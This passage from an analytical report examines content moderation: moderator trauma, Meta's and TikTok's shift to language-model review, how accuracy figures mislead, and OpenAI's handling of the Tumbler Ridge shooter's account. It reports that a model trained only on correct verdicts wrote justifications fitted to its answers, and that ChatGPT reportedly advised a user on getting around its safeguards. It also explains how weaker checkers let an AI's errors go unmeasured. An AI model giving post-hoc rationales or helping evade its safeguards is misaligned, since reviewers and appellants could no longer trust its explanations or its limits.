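Secondary traumatic stress, meaning trauma symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering, barely changed among the 131. It rose from 20.2 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50, which could be due to chance. Burnout rose slightly, while resilience and satisfaction from helping others fell slightly. General stress averaged 12.0 among new moderators and 15.1 at the last measurement, moving from the "low" to the "moderate" range. But the company added that questionnaire late, so the two averages come from different people.

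Savio and colleagues conclude that the programme may have kept people stable. There was no control group, so stability could equally mean that the job does little harm in the first year, or that TaskUs, which gives every applicant for moderation work a psychological screening test, hires people who can stand it. The published averages also imply that the 180 people missing from the last measurement were already more burnt out at the second, with an average score of 19.4 compared with 17.7 for the 131 who remained. If some of them left because they were burnt out, the final results look better than they should.

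No one has shown that the programme works, which weakens the researchers' argument that it would be unethical to withhold it from a control group. TaskUs could also avoid the problem by giving the programme to everyone but choosing at random which teams start first or, as the researchers suggest, by comparing two versions.

Ordinary counselling has equally uncertain benefits. In the survey by Spence and DeMarco, people who used their company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but were not significantly less distressed. People who worried about confidentiality were much more distressed, whether or not they used the services. An employer could address that worry fairly cheaply by having an independent provider run the counselling and keep the records.

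### Does automation spare people?

Companies often present automation as a way to protect moderators. It clearly does protect them from copies of material already in a matching bank, which would otherwise have reached many different moderators, most of them seeing the video for the first time. Platforms publish how many posts their software acts on, but none of these studies measured how many viewings this prevented or whether moderators' health improved as a result.

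We have to infer what happens to the rest of the queue. Suppose a moderator reviews 1,000 posts a shift, 100 of them graphic. The company then introduces software that removes some posts from the queue, and it cuts staff so that each remaining moderator still reviews 1,000.

| | Before | Software clears 80% of mild and 50% of graphic posts | Software clears 50% of mild and 90% of graphic posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
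| Mild posts left from the original 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 450 |
| Graphic posts left from the original 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Graphic share of the queue | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Graphic posts per moderator per shift | 100 | 217 | 22 |

In the middle column, moderators together see half as many graphic posts, but each remaining moderator sees more than twice as many as before. If the company kept all its staff and let them review fewer posts, each would see 50 graphic posts. In the last column, moderators are better off even with the staff cuts. The same technology can therefore make the job better or worse, depending on which posts it clears and how the company uses the time saved.

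There are reasons to expect the harsher outcome on some platforms. Meta ranks waiting posts by severity, among other things, so a smaller staff will spend more of its time on the worst ones. In 2020, Facebook brought some reviewers back to the office to handle sensitive content. But the posts that are hardest for software to classify are often jokes, slang and political arguments, which may be tedious to review but are seldom traumatic. Nobody has published a before-and-after comparison of what individual moderators see.

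A harsher queue would also expose moderators to more distressing material than the clinical studies covered. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear effect of exposure among people who mostly saw distressing material for up to four hours a day. That finding doesn't show that moderators can safely work eight-hour shifts in which nearly every item is distressing.

Automation also exposes people to harmful material, because someone has to label a classifier's training examples, as Das and colleagues point out. They cite an earlier project in which even labelling news articles gave some annotators nightmares. Sama's work for OpenAI moved this exposure from people who review posts to people who prepare training data. People who test AI models for harmful output may face similar risks. Total exposure probably still falls, because one label can help software make millions of decisions. But the people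 who remain exposed may work for a different contractor, under a job title that few people associate with trauma.

Companies could find out much of this from the records they already keep of which posts each moderator opened, for how long, and how severe the posts were. They could compare these records from before and after introducing new software, and pay independent clinicians to interview moderators when they start, during the job and after they leave. The interviews after they leave are especially important because surveys of current staff miss anyone who became too ill to stay.

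## Meta and TikTok replace reviewers with AI

Meta and TikTok now employ fewer people to review posts and leave more decisions to AI. Meta says its newest systems make fewer mistakes than people. Some of its employees say the systems remove harmless posts and that too few colleagues are left to correct these mistakes. Both claims could be true, because Meta's figures are averages and employees mostly hear about the cases that went wrong.

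### From fewer automated checks to fewer reviewers

Meta first cut back its automated enforcement. In January 2025, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*, it refocused its software on severe violations, such as those involving drugs and terrorism, and said it would review less severe ones only if a user reported them. This was bound to reduce wrongful removals, because the software would no longer mistake jokes for insults, but also to leave more violations up. According to TechRound's summary of Meta's report for the first quarter of 2025, bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of content views to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to tuning its filters to make fewer mistakes.

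Language models were already doing some of the work. That spring, Meta wrote that the models were "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas" (quoted in WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*). Meta used them, among other things, to take posts out of review queues when they classified the posts as harmless with high confidence. A mistake here leaves a violation online, and the person who posted it has no reason to appeal, so such mistakes are easy to overlook.

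Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outsourcing firms. The AI would take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, along with areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing tactics. People would design and test the systems and make the highest-stakes decisions. *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI*, a Bloomberg story in The Star, reports that the new tools are built on large language models and quotes Meta as saying that they already "consistently perform better" than current methods. Meta's announcement, however, described this as a condition for using the systems, not as a result they had achieved.

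The change came faster than the announcement suggested. In June the *Financial Times* reported that language models had replaced half of all requests for human review, and that Meta wanted them to handle 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year (summarized in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, 2026). *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) leaves out the words "certain types", which makes the plan sound broader than it was. The newspaper's sources said Meta mainly wanted to save billions of dollars to help fund its AI investments. Meta denied this and said the purpose was better moderation.

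Meta had also announced 8,000 layoffs in May, some of them in the teams that deal with abuse, according to APC. In November employees told *The Guardian* that they were working in "skeleton teams". Two articles interpret this to mean that some teams had lost half their staff, but they differ about other teams. bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) says these had lost two-thirds, while Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) says they had lost one-third.

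### How a language model applies a written policy

An ordinary classifier is trained only on posts that reviewers have labelled, not on the text of the rule it enforces. If the rule changes, reviewers have to label new examples and engineers have to retrain the classifier. To learn Facebook's 2019 exception for people who had just gone through a break-up, for example, a classifier would have needed many labelled break-up posts. With a language model, someone on the policy team can add a sentence about the exception to the model's instructions.

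In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta describe how a large language model can review posts. The model receives a task instruction, the policy and the post, along with details such as the account's bio, stated country and recent posts. It works through the policy step by step, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. The system then compares the probability the model assigned to "violation" with a threshold, as it would with a classifier's score.

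These probabilities are often a poor guide to how doubtful a case is. By the time the model gives its verdict, it has usually reached a conclusion in its reasoning, so the probability comes out close to 0 or 1. Few posts get a middling score, which is the range that platforms send to people. One remedy is to have the model reason about the same post several times and average the results:

$$P(\text{violation}\mid q)\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(\text{violation}\mid r_i,q)$$

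Here *q* is everything the model receives and $r_i$ is its *i*-th line of reasoning. If three of four lines of reasoning conclude that a post is a threat and the fourth concludes that it is a joke, the score is about 0.75, and the post can go to a reviewer. Liu and colleagues also had the model give a first verdict, answer specific questions about the evidence and then decide again. On one task, with the threshold set so that 90% of flags were correct, this procedure raised recall from 5% to 59%.

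The method still needs human labels, but far fewer of them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers for each post, and training strengthens the ones that receive the highest reward, for example for matching an expert's label. A few hundred examples often worked as well as tens of thousands in conventional training. However, a few bad labels among 300 could harm the model more than the same number among 30,000.

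Rewarding the model for correct verdicts shortened its explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and it increasingly wrote justifications to fit the answer. Liu and colleagues got better results by also rewarding good reasoning, usually as graded by another language model. On one task, recall rose from 58% to 71% and precision from 43% to 54%, which means nearly half of the flags were still wrong. This was a small model, though, and Meta's live systems may do much better. Anyone hearing an appeal should still treat the model's explanation with caution, because it may not be the reason for the removal.

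A language model can read the whole policy every time it judges a post. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counts 26,298 words in Meta's policies, which no moderator with 19 seconds per post can consult. To test how much the text matters, the researchers gave models increasing amounts of Bluesky's much shorter policy. Models given only the names and definitions of the violations flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number flagged. Hurried moderators tend to forget exceptions, so language models may have their clearest advantage in applying them.

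It is less clear how much of the text the models use. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to cite the rules behind their decisions, each cited only about half of the 177 rules. The models may have overlooked the other rules, or few posts in the sample may have called for them.

Cost helps explain why Meta is replacing reviewers rather than its older software. Running Google's Gemini 3.5 on 4,000 posts with the full Bluesky policy cost about 49 dollars, or 1.2 cents per post. At that price, checking Facebook's 60 billion posts a month would cost around 735 million dollars, so cheaper software has to scan them first. A reviewer who earns 20 dollars an hour and makes 1,500 decisions in eight hours costs nearly 11 cents per post. At two dollars an hour, the cost falls to about one cent, slightly less than the model's. Meta probably pays less than this to run its own models, but its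 savings will still depend heavily on where the reviewers worked.

### What Meta's percentages measure

In March Meta said its AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with an error rate more than 60% lower. Since June it has said that its newer systems, on average, make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. If the two sets of figures are based on similar measures, other areas must have improved much less than solicitation, and some may have got worse.

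Meta has not said which people it compared the AI with or how long they had for each post. If they were contractors rushing to meet a quota, some of the AI's advantage comes from the quota. The comparison would still be fair for a company deciding whether to replace its current arrangements, but it would not show that people are worse than the AI at moderation when they have time to think.

It is also unclear what counts as a mistake. The table below assumes that a mistake is a wrongful removal and that the mistake rate is the share of removals that are wrong. In this invented example, human reviewers remove a million posts, 10% of them wrongly. The middle column applies Meta's two percentages to the same posts. In the last column, the AI also checks posts that reviewers would never have reached.

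| | People | AI, same posts | AI, more posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posts removed | 1,000,000 | 1,084,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Share removed wrongly | 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Violations removed | 900,000 | 990,000 | 1,187,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 100,000 | 94,000 | 113,000 |

On the same posts, AI removes more violations and makes 6% fewer wrongful removals. But AI also makes it less expensive to check more posts. Once total removals grow by more than about 15%, there are more wrongful removals than before, even though the error rate is 13% lower. In the last column, 287,000 more violations are removed, but 13,000 more people lose a harmless post. Meta might reasonably accept that, although those people will notice only that moderation has got worse.

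An average can hide a bad result for one kind of post, just as it can for one language. In a hypothetical case, nine in ten removals are routine spam and scams, the rest are political posts, and human reviewers get 10% of each group wrong. An AI that gets 7% of the routine removals and 24% of the political ones wrong would have an overall error rate of 8.7%. That is the same 13% improvement, but the error rate on political posts has more than doubled. The employees who spoke to *The Guardian* complained about this kind of case, where meaning depends on nuance, especially outside English.

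Accuracy figures can also combine wrongful removals with missed violations, so an overall score doesn't show which error a platform should expect. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini scored well overall but missed nearly a fifth of harmful content, while Llama 3.1 8B, an older and smaller model, tended to flag everything.

Meta may since have changed the model it tested. According to heise, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and by June had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Yet Meta's spokespeople gave the same 13% and 10% in June, July and November, so either the new model scored exactly the same or the figures come from one round of tests, possibly on a model Meta no longer uses. Results can differ greatly between models. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models identical instructions, Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 55% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a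 precision of 31%.

### Comparisons outside Meta

Majumdar and colleagues compared models with a moderation system already in use. They labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts themselves, with two researchers judging each post and a third settling disagreements. These are the results for 1,000 posts drawn at random:

| | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bluesky's own system of software and moderators | 100% | 12% |
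| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% |
| Gemma 4, a smaller model that anyone can download | 42% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% |

The researchers conclude that language models substantially outperform Bluesky's system, because the best one, Gemini, has nearly three times its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. That is a good reason to use Gemini to choose posts for people to check, but not to let it remove posts alone, since 45 of every 100 posts it flagged were harmless. On the platform with 100 million daily posts in the first example, it would wrongly flag more than a million posts a day.

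Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts broke a rule, so the recall figures are rough. Gemini's true recall could be from just under half to about four fifths. The researchers are not professional moderators, and Bluesky may have left some posts up because its staff read the rules differently.

They also had trouble agreeing on hard cases. Two of them looked at cases where two models had made different decisions and judged which decision was better. Their agreement was 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Posts like these may have no correct answer to use in testing whether a person or a model is more accurate.

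*AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), an earlier comparison, tested models on brand safety, which means deciding what content advertisers would be happy to appear beside. Professional reviewers were more accurate overall, particularly in complicated cases, although Gemini models matched or beat their recall in two categories. The task differed from Meta's and the models are now more than a year old, so this does not refute Meta's figures, but it does suggest using AI as a first filter and having people check the results, as Tonneau and colleagues' simulation did for hate speech. In that simulation, about 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most exposure to hateful tweets in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many. Cutting every language team by the same percentage could therefore have very unequal effects.

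A platform that keeps only some of its reviewers has to decide which posts they should see. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) tested a possible signal for this decision. He showed 1,854 people and six language models the same pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Some pairs were easy because only one post contained a serious slur. In others, both posts had the same slur or neither had one, so the choice depended on details such as the topic or the replies.

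People took about 31% longer when the offensive language in both posts was the same, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more reasoning. When decisions were grouped by the kinds of language being compared, the correlation between people's response times and the amount of reasoning the models wrote was 0.85 to 0.93. For individual decisions, it was only 0.15 to 0.19. Noise probably explains much of that gap, since a person's response time also depends on reading speed and distractions.

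The experiment measured effort, so it doesn't show that people and models were equally accurate or that they chose the same post. But it suggests that a platform could send posts to human reviewers when a model reasons about them for unusually long. This should work better for identifying difficult kinds of post than difficult individual posts. It might not work at all with a model like the one Liu and colleagues trained, whose explanations shrank to almost nothing when the training rewarded only correct verdicts.

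New expressions are harder to handle because a model may let them through without any sign of difficulty. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that language models cannot replace people who follow how a community speaks now, because the models judge posts by past language. Someone has to notice that people are using a new code word before a policy team can add it to the instructions, even though adding it can take only minutes.

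### When the experienced reviewers leave

Meta tests its AI against experienced reviewers. If their decisions count as the correct answers, the AI cannot score higher than they do. It can beat ordinary reviewers by agreeing with the experienced ones more often than they do, but a company that replaces its ordinary reviewers still needs experienced ones to supply the answers.

Liu and colleagues explain that policy staff first label a few hundred examples, then spend about two months training expert reviewers, who then produce a few hundred labels a week. Many labels need several rounds of correction. A moderation decision can't be tested the way code can be by running it, so the process depends on these people's judgement.

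Experts need a lot of time to confirm an improvement as small as 13%. They would have to check nearly 8,000 removals by the AI and as many by people to have an 80% chance of telling an error rate of 8.7% from one of 10%. At 300 labels a week, this would take a year, and we would learn little from the result about any single language or policy. A bigger team would be faster, but Meta's teams have been shrinking.

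Meta said in March that it planned to strengthen its in-house team of specialists. However, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's later layoffs included people who judged violations and handled appeals. A former Meta employee writes in Checkstep's *Who watches the automated watchmen* that the layoffs also included people with more than ten years' experience in the field. Checkstep sells moderation services, so it stands to gain from doubts about Meta's approach. Nobody has reported how many of the reviewers who supply the test answers have left.

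If many do leave, Meta's figures could improve while its moderation gets worse. In the next example, the AI's error rate rises because people find new ways around the rules. Less experienced checkers replace the experts and miss more of the AI's mistakes, perhaps because they can see its verdict and tend to trust it.

| | Experienced checkers | Less experienced checkers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's real error rate | 8.7% | 12% |
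| Share of its mistakes that checkers notice | 95% | 60% |
| Error rate that the company measures | 8.3% | 7.2% |

Careless checkers can also make an AI look worse than it is by marking correct decisions as mistakes. This is less dangerous because engineers would look into the reported mistakes, whereas a falling error rate gives them no reason to investigate.

Meta could test each new model on a fixed set of posts that experts labelled before they left. This would show whether a model had become worse at old problems. The set would not cover new slang or recent rule changes, so some experts would have to keep adding posts.

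The same loss affects training. Meta's models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals, heise reports. As AI takes over more reviews, people make fewer decisions for later models to learn from. If engineers make up the shortfall with the AI's own decisions, later models could learn its misreadings without any person having agreed with them.

### Wrongful bans and unanswered appeals

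Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. She appealed, and Meta rejected the appeal a week later, adding, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Constantin, drawing on a *New York Times* investigation, describes the appeal as automated. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a person review appeals.

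Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, these cases are not evidence against the language models, but they do raise doubts about the appeals process, because Meta said in March that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta may not yet have applied that policy to Hanson's case, or a person may have reviewed the case too briefly to notice anything wrong.

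After hackers took over the accounts of a group Athenia Rodney had run for 17 years, she lost the accounts because of alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted it, the software classified the posts correctly but misidentified who was responsible. Reading posts more accurately might not prevent this kind of mistake, and a test that scores decisions post by post would count it as a success. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and messaged Meta staff on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

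Staff have had similar trouble inside the company. One employee told *The Guardian* of repeatedly trying to contact other teams about a problem and finding that those teams no longer existed. Another said that even people who know someone at Meta now struggle to reach anyone who can help with a complicated case, as Harrison Dupré reports. Reviewers can escalate difficult posts only if someone with more expertise is still there to receive them. An insider quoted in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* said there was too little oversight for such a rapid change.

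It is hard to tell whether wrongful removals have increased overall. The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. But the count depends on how many people know about the group and report to it, and it does not separate mistakes from justified takedowns or AI decisions from human ones. Meta denies any political bias and says users can appeal.

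### TikTok's cuts in Berlin and London

TikTok has cut moderation jobs in Berlin and London as it shifts towards AI. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) calls this approach "AI-first moderation". In August 2025 the company announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. It defends the change by pointing out that it removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them using automated detection.

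That leaves up to 5.6 million videos, or about 62,000 a day, that TikTok removed in some other way. Like Facebook's proactive rate, the percentage leaves out violations that nobody found. It also leaves out videos that reviewers checked and cleared, and the layoffs can raise it. If software removes 97 videos for every three that people remove, firing half the people and losing half their removals raises the automated share to 98.5%, although the software has not improved and more violations stay up.

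Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that people protect the public from what the software misses, including pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse. Her account suggests that the 3% included some of the worst material on the platform, in which case the percentage would be a poor measure of how much the moderators' work mattered. She no longer works for TikTok and may be more critical than those who stayed. TikTok could test her claim by having people review a random sample of the videos its software had passed, and publishing how many broke a rule and how severely.

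## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

Even when software flags the right account and people review it, the company still has to decide what to do. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over conversations about gun violence, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 that user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a staff member at the local secondary school, injured about 25 other people and shot herself.

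On a social network, other users can see a threatening post and report it. Conversations with a chatbot are private, so OpenAI was probably the only one able to report these conversations.

### Three kinds of evidence about the decision

OpenAI confirmed the ban ten days after the shooting, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Its fullest account is a letter of 26 February from its vice-president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O’Leary wrote that an automated system detected the account and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the usage policy and should be referred to the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the policy but did not refer it to the police because the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

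The internal debate is known mainly from a *Wall Street Journal* report that relied partly on unnamed sources. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarizes the report. Over several days, Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence, and about a dozen employees discussed them. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it.

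In complaints filed in September 2026, the victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They say the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that chief executive Sam Altman ratified the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes one complaint as making this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believe it but do not know it first-hand.

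Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no part. But in the statement Bond quotes, he does not deny that investigators recommended a report or that someone senior rejected it.

The disagreement among employees is reasonably well established, but the claim about Lehane is an allegation that OpenAI denies. "Overruled" may also be too strong a word if a dozen people were divided, since any decision would have gone against some of them. The plaintiffs, however, allege that the whole investigations team recommended a report. If so, managers rejected the advice of the people OpenAI employs to assess threats, which would be much harder to defend.

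### Which layers worked

| Layer | What happened | Did it work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Software flagged the first account in June 2025 | Yes |
| Policy judgement | OpenAI found a violation, but no credible and imminent planning | Yes on the usage policy, disputed on the danger |
| Account action | OpenAI banned the account | Yes, for that account |
| Outside referral | OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting | No |
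| Detection of return | OpenAI missed a second account until after the shooting | No |

OpenAI's decision to ban the account without calling the police was consistent. Losing a chatbot account is a minor penalty, while a police visit can be frightening or dangerous, so a company should want stronger evidence for a referral than for a ban. The dispute is about how much stronger that evidence should be.

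OpenAI's failure to notice Van Rootselaar's return is less ambiguous. The company already had a system for recognizing banned users who open new accounts, but O'Leary wrote that it discovered the second account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public, and then gave the account to the police. O'Leary did not explain how Van Rootselaar avoided detection, or whether software had flagged any conversations on the new account. If it had, reviewers would have had another chance to consider a referral, even without knowing who the user was.

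OpenAI's defence in court makes this question more pressing. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch article, reports the company's claim that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested more than 500 times that she seek professional help. OpenAI also said that after updates in autumn 2025 she complained about the more cautious answers and said she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

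OpenAI had banned the first account months earlier, so those autumn conversations almost certainly took place on the second. The company presents the refusals as evidence that ChatGPT behaved responsibly. But if several hundred of them happened on the second account, they could also have been a reason to review it. A single refusal means little, because ChatGPT sometimes refuses harmless requests, but accounts with hundreds of refusals about violence should be rare enough for a person to check. *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had also advised her on getting around its safeguards. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively.

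Her plan to switch to another model also shows that a ban or a refusal affects only one company's product. Of the five layers, only a referral to the police could have led to action that did not depend on which chatbot she used.

### When staff and managers disagree

OpenAI staff disagreed about more than this one account. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, another summary of the *Journal*'s reporting, describes a meeting where employees pushed for more referrals than the 15 to 30 OpenAI typically made each year. The legal team argued for protecting users' privacy.

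Moderators elsewhere often lack the authority to act on their doubts, but these employees apparently reached senior managers. A referral seems to have required both a reviewer's concern and a manager's approval, so one manager's refusal could block a warning. This resembles the both-must-agree principle.

Letting any reviewer contact the police could mean many more mistaken reports. As a compromise, OpenAI could have an independent threat-assessment specialist decide whenever investigators and managers disagree, and require managers to write down why they reject a recommendation. Such a record from June 2025 would also make it much easier to settle the dispute about who decided what.

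### How OpenAI changed its test

Gizmodo noted that before the shooting, OpenAI had said publicly that reviewers could report someone who posed an imminent threat to others. In practice, staff seem to have looked for something close to a plan. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She wrote that under the revised criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

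She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds that software uses to flag violence. ChatGPT would refer people in distress to local support.

In April OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described the current procedure. Software flags an account or conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context, including earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case. Investigators assess the most serious cases against structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". When it bans someone, it may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop new ones. Users can appeal.

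The published test therefore reads much the same as before. OpenAI may apply it very differently, but outsiders cannot tell how much the threshold has moved without knowing how many accounts the company refers.

O'Leary wrote 16 days after the shooting that OpenAI had begun working with experts on its referral criteria several months earlier, but she did not say when the new criteria took effect. If they were in force before 10 February, OpenAI could have used them to recheck accounts it had banned for violence under the old ones, and might have referred Van Rootselaar's in time. A company that changes its referral criteria could review its most serious past cases, much as Meta's matching banks scan old posts.

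Altman wrote in a letter to the town dated 23 April that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) points out that the letter contained no specific policy commitments and that OpenAI could at any time reverse the changes O'Leary had announced. Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats.

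### What a lower threshold would cost

With a lower threshold, the police would probably have heard about Van Rootselaar eight months before the attack. They would also have received the private conversations of many people who were never going to hurt anyone, such as novelists, gamers and teenagers with violent fantasies.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year that software has flagged for violence, and ten of them belong to people who will later attack someone. Suppose also that the police stop one in five of the future attackers they hear about.

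| | Strict test | Looser test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts referred | 30 | 1,000 |
| Future attackers referred | 3 | 8 |
| Other people referred | 27 | 992 |
| Future attackers not referred | 7 | 2 |
| Attacks prevented, on average | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The looser test prevents one more attack a year, but OpenAI reports 965 more harmless people to the police. Many people would accept that if the attack were a school shooting and each report led only to a quiet check of police records. They might not if most of the attacks were fist fights, or if the police sent armed officers each time. If one report in 500 led to the police seriously injuring or killing someone, the looser test would cause about two such incidents for every extra attack it prevented.

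People were already debating that risk publicly when OpenAI disclosed that it reported some users. Futurism collected objections that armed officers often make a mental health crisis worse. It also asked how OpenAI would stop "swatting", in which someone poses as another person and makes threats so that the police raid that person's home. People who expect to be reported may also stop telling ChatGPT about violent thoughts, which would keep it from directing them to help.

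The case for a lower threshold depends partly on what the police already know. GMA Network reported that police had previously visited Van Rootselaar's home and that she had a history of mental health problems. Suppose her conversations alone suggested a 1% chance of an attack, and earlier police visits were ten times as common among future attackers as among other flagged users. An officer who knew about the visits would put the chance at about 9%. OpenAI, not knowing about them, would still put it at 1%, so it should not wait until its own evidence is conclusive.

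The Decoder adds that she had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. A police force that received reports from both companies could connect them, while each company alone might dismiss its own evidence as fantasy. But the police can do this only if they have time to investigate, and a force that receives thousands of weak reports has the same problem as moderators with an overloaded review queue.

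OpenAI could also make each referral less harmful. It could send only the relevant messages, not the user's whole history, and say how uncertain it is. For people who seem more distressed than dangerous, it could contact someone other than the police. OpenAI already notifies parents in some cases involving teenagers, and in April it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact. But these features are meant for users who need support, and would be a poor response to a serious threat against others.

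### Judging the decision without hindsight

In June 2025, the shooter's account was one of an unknown number that software had flagged for violence, and nobody knew which of those users, if any, would kill someone. If 200 of the accounts contained equally alarming conversations and only one user later killed anyone, OpenAI's decision looks much more reasonable than if hers was by far the most alarming.

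The missing comparison also weakens OpenAI's assurance that it would refer the account today. Anyone who reassesses it now knows that the user killed eight people, and will find the warning signs easier to see. A fairer test would mix her conversations with those from several hundred other flagged accounts, remove names and dates, and ask experts who did not recognize the case which accounts they would refer. If they chose hers and only 20 others, OpenAI probably made a poor decision in 2025. If they chose half the sample, including hers, the new criteria may work mainly by sending far more people to the police.

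The decision is also harder to judge because Van Rootselaar killed people eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right in June that no attack was imminent. If so, its staff applied the test correctly, and the problem was the test itself, which excludes danger that develops slowly. Dropping the imminence requirement would catch more of these cases but also flag many people whose anger would pass without intervention.

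Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Officers might have found weapons or arranged treatment. They might also have spoken to her, found no grounds to act and left, and they had already been to the home. Even a 10% chance of preventing eight deaths could have made a warning well worth giving, but that is a much weaker claim than saying OpenAI's silence caused the deaths.

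### Lawsuits, regulators and proposed laws

By September 2026, the California litigation had grown to 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Eby blamed OpenAI for the newest claims, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia's government filed its own lawsuit that month. The province's attorney general said the company had refused to hand over the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

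OpenAI has offered several defences. In September it argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). By November it was arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

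OpenAI also denies that it had a legal duty to warn the police. A psychotherapist may have such a duty when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, but OpenAI says this duty does not extend to chatbot companies. A therapist knows the patient and has clinical training, while OpenAI had only text from a stranger. But OpenAI employs people to assess threats, and some of them reportedly thought this one was serious.

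On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the conversations wholesale in the court filings. Bot Mutiny reports that she allowed redactions only for weapon-making instructions and references to third parties. The parties still had to discuss how much of the full chat logs to seal. No court had decided whether OpenAI was liable.

Regulators had not reached a conclusion either. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company challenged the order in court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). In June, several U.S. states opened a joint investigation into possible harm to users (Fortune, 2026).

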